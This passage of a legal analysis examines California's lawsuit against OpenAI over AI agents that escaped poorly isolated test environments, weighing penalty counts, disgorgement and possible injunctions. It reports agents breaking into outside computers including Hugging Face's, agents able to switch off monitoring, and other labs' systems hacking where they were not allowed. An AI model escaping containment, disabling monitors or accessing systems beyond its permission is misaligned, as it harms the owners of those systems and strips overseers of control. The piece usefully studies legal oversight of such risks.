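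There may be even fewer than 80 violations. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, but some of the others may never have reached an outsider's computer. If only ten of the 80 counted as unfair business acts, the maximum penalty would fall to $25,000 per defendant.

The statute doesn't define a violation, so courts choose how to count violations based on the misconduct. The table shows some possibilities. The last row assumes that OpenAI published a misleading statement about its test environments and that a million people in California read it.

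| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to test without adequate isolation | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each reader of the misleading statement | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

Bonta's best argument for a large number of violations comes from *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the pelvic mesh case, in which the court counted individual misleading communications rather than marketing campaigns. If each reader of a blog post counted as a violation, a million readers would mean a penalty of $1.25 billion at the $1,250 per violation the trial judge chose in that case. The appeals court removed about $42 million of penalties for sales conversations because the state had no evidence of what the sales staff had said. Bonta would have less trouble with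 a blog post, since the text survives and server logs would give at least a rough count of its readers.

The comparison with Johnson & Johnson has weaknesses. That company's brochures and advertisements promoted a medical device to doctors and patients, while few people who read about OpenAI's test environments were deciding whether to buy anything. The penalties in that case also came partly from California's false advertising law, which the caption of the OpenAI complaint doesn't list. OpenAI would say a court should count each statement once, however many people read it.

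Counting readers would also make the penalty have little to do with danger. A developer with a popular blog could owe billions of dollars, while one that ran the same tests and said nothing about them would owe almost nothing. A judge can partly correct for this, because the law requires courts to consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and how much the defendant owns. But these factors only affect the amount for each violation, which is capped at $2,500.

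The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more than $200,000. Suppose proper isolation would have delayed a new model by two weeks, and the model earns $100 million in profit a week. OpenAI would then have gained $200 million by testing carelessly. Bonta would have to prove how long the delay would have been and how much OpenAI earned by avoiding it, which would be difficult for a model that OpenAI was still testing.

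NPR reports that California wants monetary damages, but the caption doesn't list them. Hugging Face may have its own damages claim for the cost of responding to the attack.

### Changing how OpenAI tests its models

The injunction matters most because it is the only remedy that would directly make OpenAI's next test safer. Engadget reports that the order Bonta wants would require OpenAI to have monitoring systems and secure testing environments, but the judge would have to be more specific. An order could require outside experts to try to break out of the testing environment before OpenAI tests a more capable model in it. It could also require that someone with the power to stop the test be on duty throughout, and give OpenAI 72 hours to warn the owner of any computer its agents enter. OpenAI took 84 days to warn Services Australia.

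Bonta may be able to get temporary restrictions while the case continues. The Unfair Competition Law expressly provides for injunctions, so if he shows that he will probably win, he could use California's presumption in favour of governments.

OpenAI can argue that a court order is no longer necessary. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that don't follow its instructions. A judge would ask whether the misconduct is likely to happen again. Bonta can cite OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could switch off monitoring. He can also cite research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That research is a good reason for a court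 to supervise OpenAI, but it also means that today's precautions may not work on next year's models.

Pusateri also said the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they weren't supposed to access. If no developer could reliably prevent this in July, a careful one might have failed too. But if every major developer already knew about the problem, OpenAI can hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable. And if no developer can reliably contain a model, a careful one may have to postpone the test.

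An order would bind only OpenAI. Its rivals would learn what one California judge considers inadequate, and those based in the state would have reason to expect the same treatment. But they could all keep their test environments until someone sued them, and in the meantime OpenAI would bear costs that they avoided.

No ruling in the case had become public by early December. Bonta could get his order sooner by settling, and a court could enforce the agreement like any other judgment. But OpenAI's internal records might then stay private, and the next attorney general to bring such a case still wouldn't know whether these laws cover a danger that hasn't hurt anyone.
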